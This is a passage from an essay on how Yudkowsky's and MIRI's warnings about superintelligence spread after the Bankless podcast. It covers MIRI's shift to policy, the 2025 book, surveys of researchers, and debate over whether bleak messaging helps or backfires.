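The episode probably had very little effect on how worried the public became in 2023. It had more effect on how Yudkowsky spent that year, and through him it contributed something to the TIME article and the question at the White House. It was only one of several influences on these, and the article was a response to a letter that would have existed without the episode.

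### MIRI turns to politics

In January 2024, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, also changed direction, announcing that it would put public communication and policy ahead of research. For two decades it had mainly addressed people who might do technical work. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If they would not yet agree to that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

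Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, said one reason for the decision was that he and his colleagues no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was nine years until AGI. He also had more hope in politics than before, because the public and policymakers had been more receptive than MIRI expected. He cited the reception of the Bankless interview and of the TIME article, which had been the magazine's most visited page for a week.

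Bankless is therefore part of MIRI's own explanation, but not the main part. Bourgon used the word "pivotal" only for the public statements of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and mentioned the extinction statement alongside them. He also wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. His best example of the new mood was a Senate forum he attended in December 2023, which Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone present for their probability of doom.

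Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities in a note to the announcement. She thought research was what MIRI did comparatively well, at least beyond the short term. In her view, governments and laboratories needed technical evidence and workable safety standards more than the public needed philosophical arguments. By April 2024 MIRI had started a team for roughly this kind of work, on the technical side of regulation, with two members and plans to grow to five to eight.

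The largest product of the new strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025 and which became a *New York Times* bestseller. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a newspaper profile of Yudkowsky, describes the book as a mass-market version of the case the two had been making to AI insiders for years. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die.

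The main difference between the podcast and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the "if." Bankless called its episode *We're All Gonna Die*, which leaves a listener nothing to do. The book's title makes the same disaster depend on a choice, so a reader who believes it has a reason to support a ban on building superintelligence. Yudkowsky was no more hopeful about alignment in 2025 than in 2023, but he could now ask people who were not researchers to support that ban.

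The book settled little among experts. DT Next reported that Yudkowsky's bluntness had led some people to dismiss him as an extremist or a crank. A month after the book's publication, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* described a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggested that most were not concerned about an existential threat. The people building AI therefore do not seem to generally expect it to kill everyone, despite the impression headlines can give. The survey is weaker evidence that they think the risk is negligible. In the survey that Scott Alexander cited in 2023, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of doom at 5–10%, and someone who gives that answer may still worry more about other things.

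Safety groups have since taken their message to people with much larger followings than the Bankless hosts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the groups were recruiting online creators, mostly science educators and people who already posted about AI. They had approached the hosts of Veritasium, a popular science channel on YouTube, among others. The newspaper added that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Five months later, the heads of several leading AI laboratories were calling for a slowdown.

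### Is such a bleak message a mistake?

People who shared Yudkowsky's fears were among the first to criticize how he expressed them. On the day the TIME article appeared, a reader who wanted more alignment research predicted on the EA Forum that the call for a ban would fail. He thought it would make the field lose its credibility and alienate people who wanted both safety and the benefits of AI. Soon afterwards he wrote that the article had "blown up way more than I expected", that Jeff Bezos had begun following Yudkowsky on Twitter, and that he could now imagine far more money going into alignment.

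Another reader tried to find out by sending the article to four friends who did not work on AI or belong to the effective altruism movement, from which most of the forum's readers came. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts and favoured slowing down drastically. Another found it intuitive that something powerful, fast-moving and poorly understood was dangerous, and wanted safeguards, but found the article overwrought and thought the argument had missing links. Both doubted parts of the case but still supported acting on it, which is roughly the reaction Yudkowsky's friends had described to him. However, the reader had chosen friends who were intelligent and reasonable, and they were answering someone they knew, so their reactions may not be typical.

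A larger test gave a less encouraging result. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, researchers asked people for the probability that advanced AI would make humanity extinct or largely powerless. They then showed each person one of eleven short texts, including a control, and asked again. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the rest left it unchanged. In an earlier round, far more people had lowered their estimate than raised it.

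These were brief written arguments, so we can't tell from the result how people respond to a long interview with two frightened hosts. But it does suggest that the argument alone rarely changes minds. If the Bankless episode persuaded people who would not have been persuaded by a summary, the hosts' reaction may be part of the reason.

Some of the article's defenders thought that it could succeed without persuading anyone to accept its conclusion, because a demand for a worldwide ban makes a six-month pause or a licensing law look moderate. One reader cited evidence from other movements that extreme demands can increase support for milder groups, but admitted that there was little of it. A reader who liked the article's strategy still worried that it could backfire. If AI went on improving for several years and nothing terrible happened, people would conclude that the pessimists had overreacted,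 and it would be harder to raise the alarm again.

Bleak warnings can also backfire, because an ambitious person who hears that superintelligence is possible and extremely dangerous may decide that he had better build it first. According to DT Next, Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". In 2010 Yudkowsky also introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became an investor. This is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's earlier work than to the TIME article, which made clear that he wanted nobody to build superintelligence.

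The charge of fatalism fits the podcast better than what came after. On Bankless, Yudkowsky told a frightened host that he had no good answer to what a young listener should do. In an article five weeks later, he was just as frightening but asked for a specific policy. One EA Forum reader commented that the article had reduced him to tears, and ended by repeating Yudkowsky's demand to shut everything down.

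The message remained discouraging for researchers, because MIRI was now telling the public that alignment would not be ready in time. A commenter on MIRI's announcement regretted the "miasma of generalized hopelessness" and thought it might put people off trying. By the commenter's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever worked on the problem with original ideas, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, before Einstein showed they could do without it. A field can look stuck until somebody drops a wrong assumption, so slow progress by a handful of people is weak evidence that the problem is hopeless.

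Another commenter worried that if alignment appeared to make progress, most people could not tell whether the progress was real, and MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A third reader thought MIRI should say what it believed regardless. If it turned out to be wrong about alignment, he wrote, people ought to trust it less on other subjects too.
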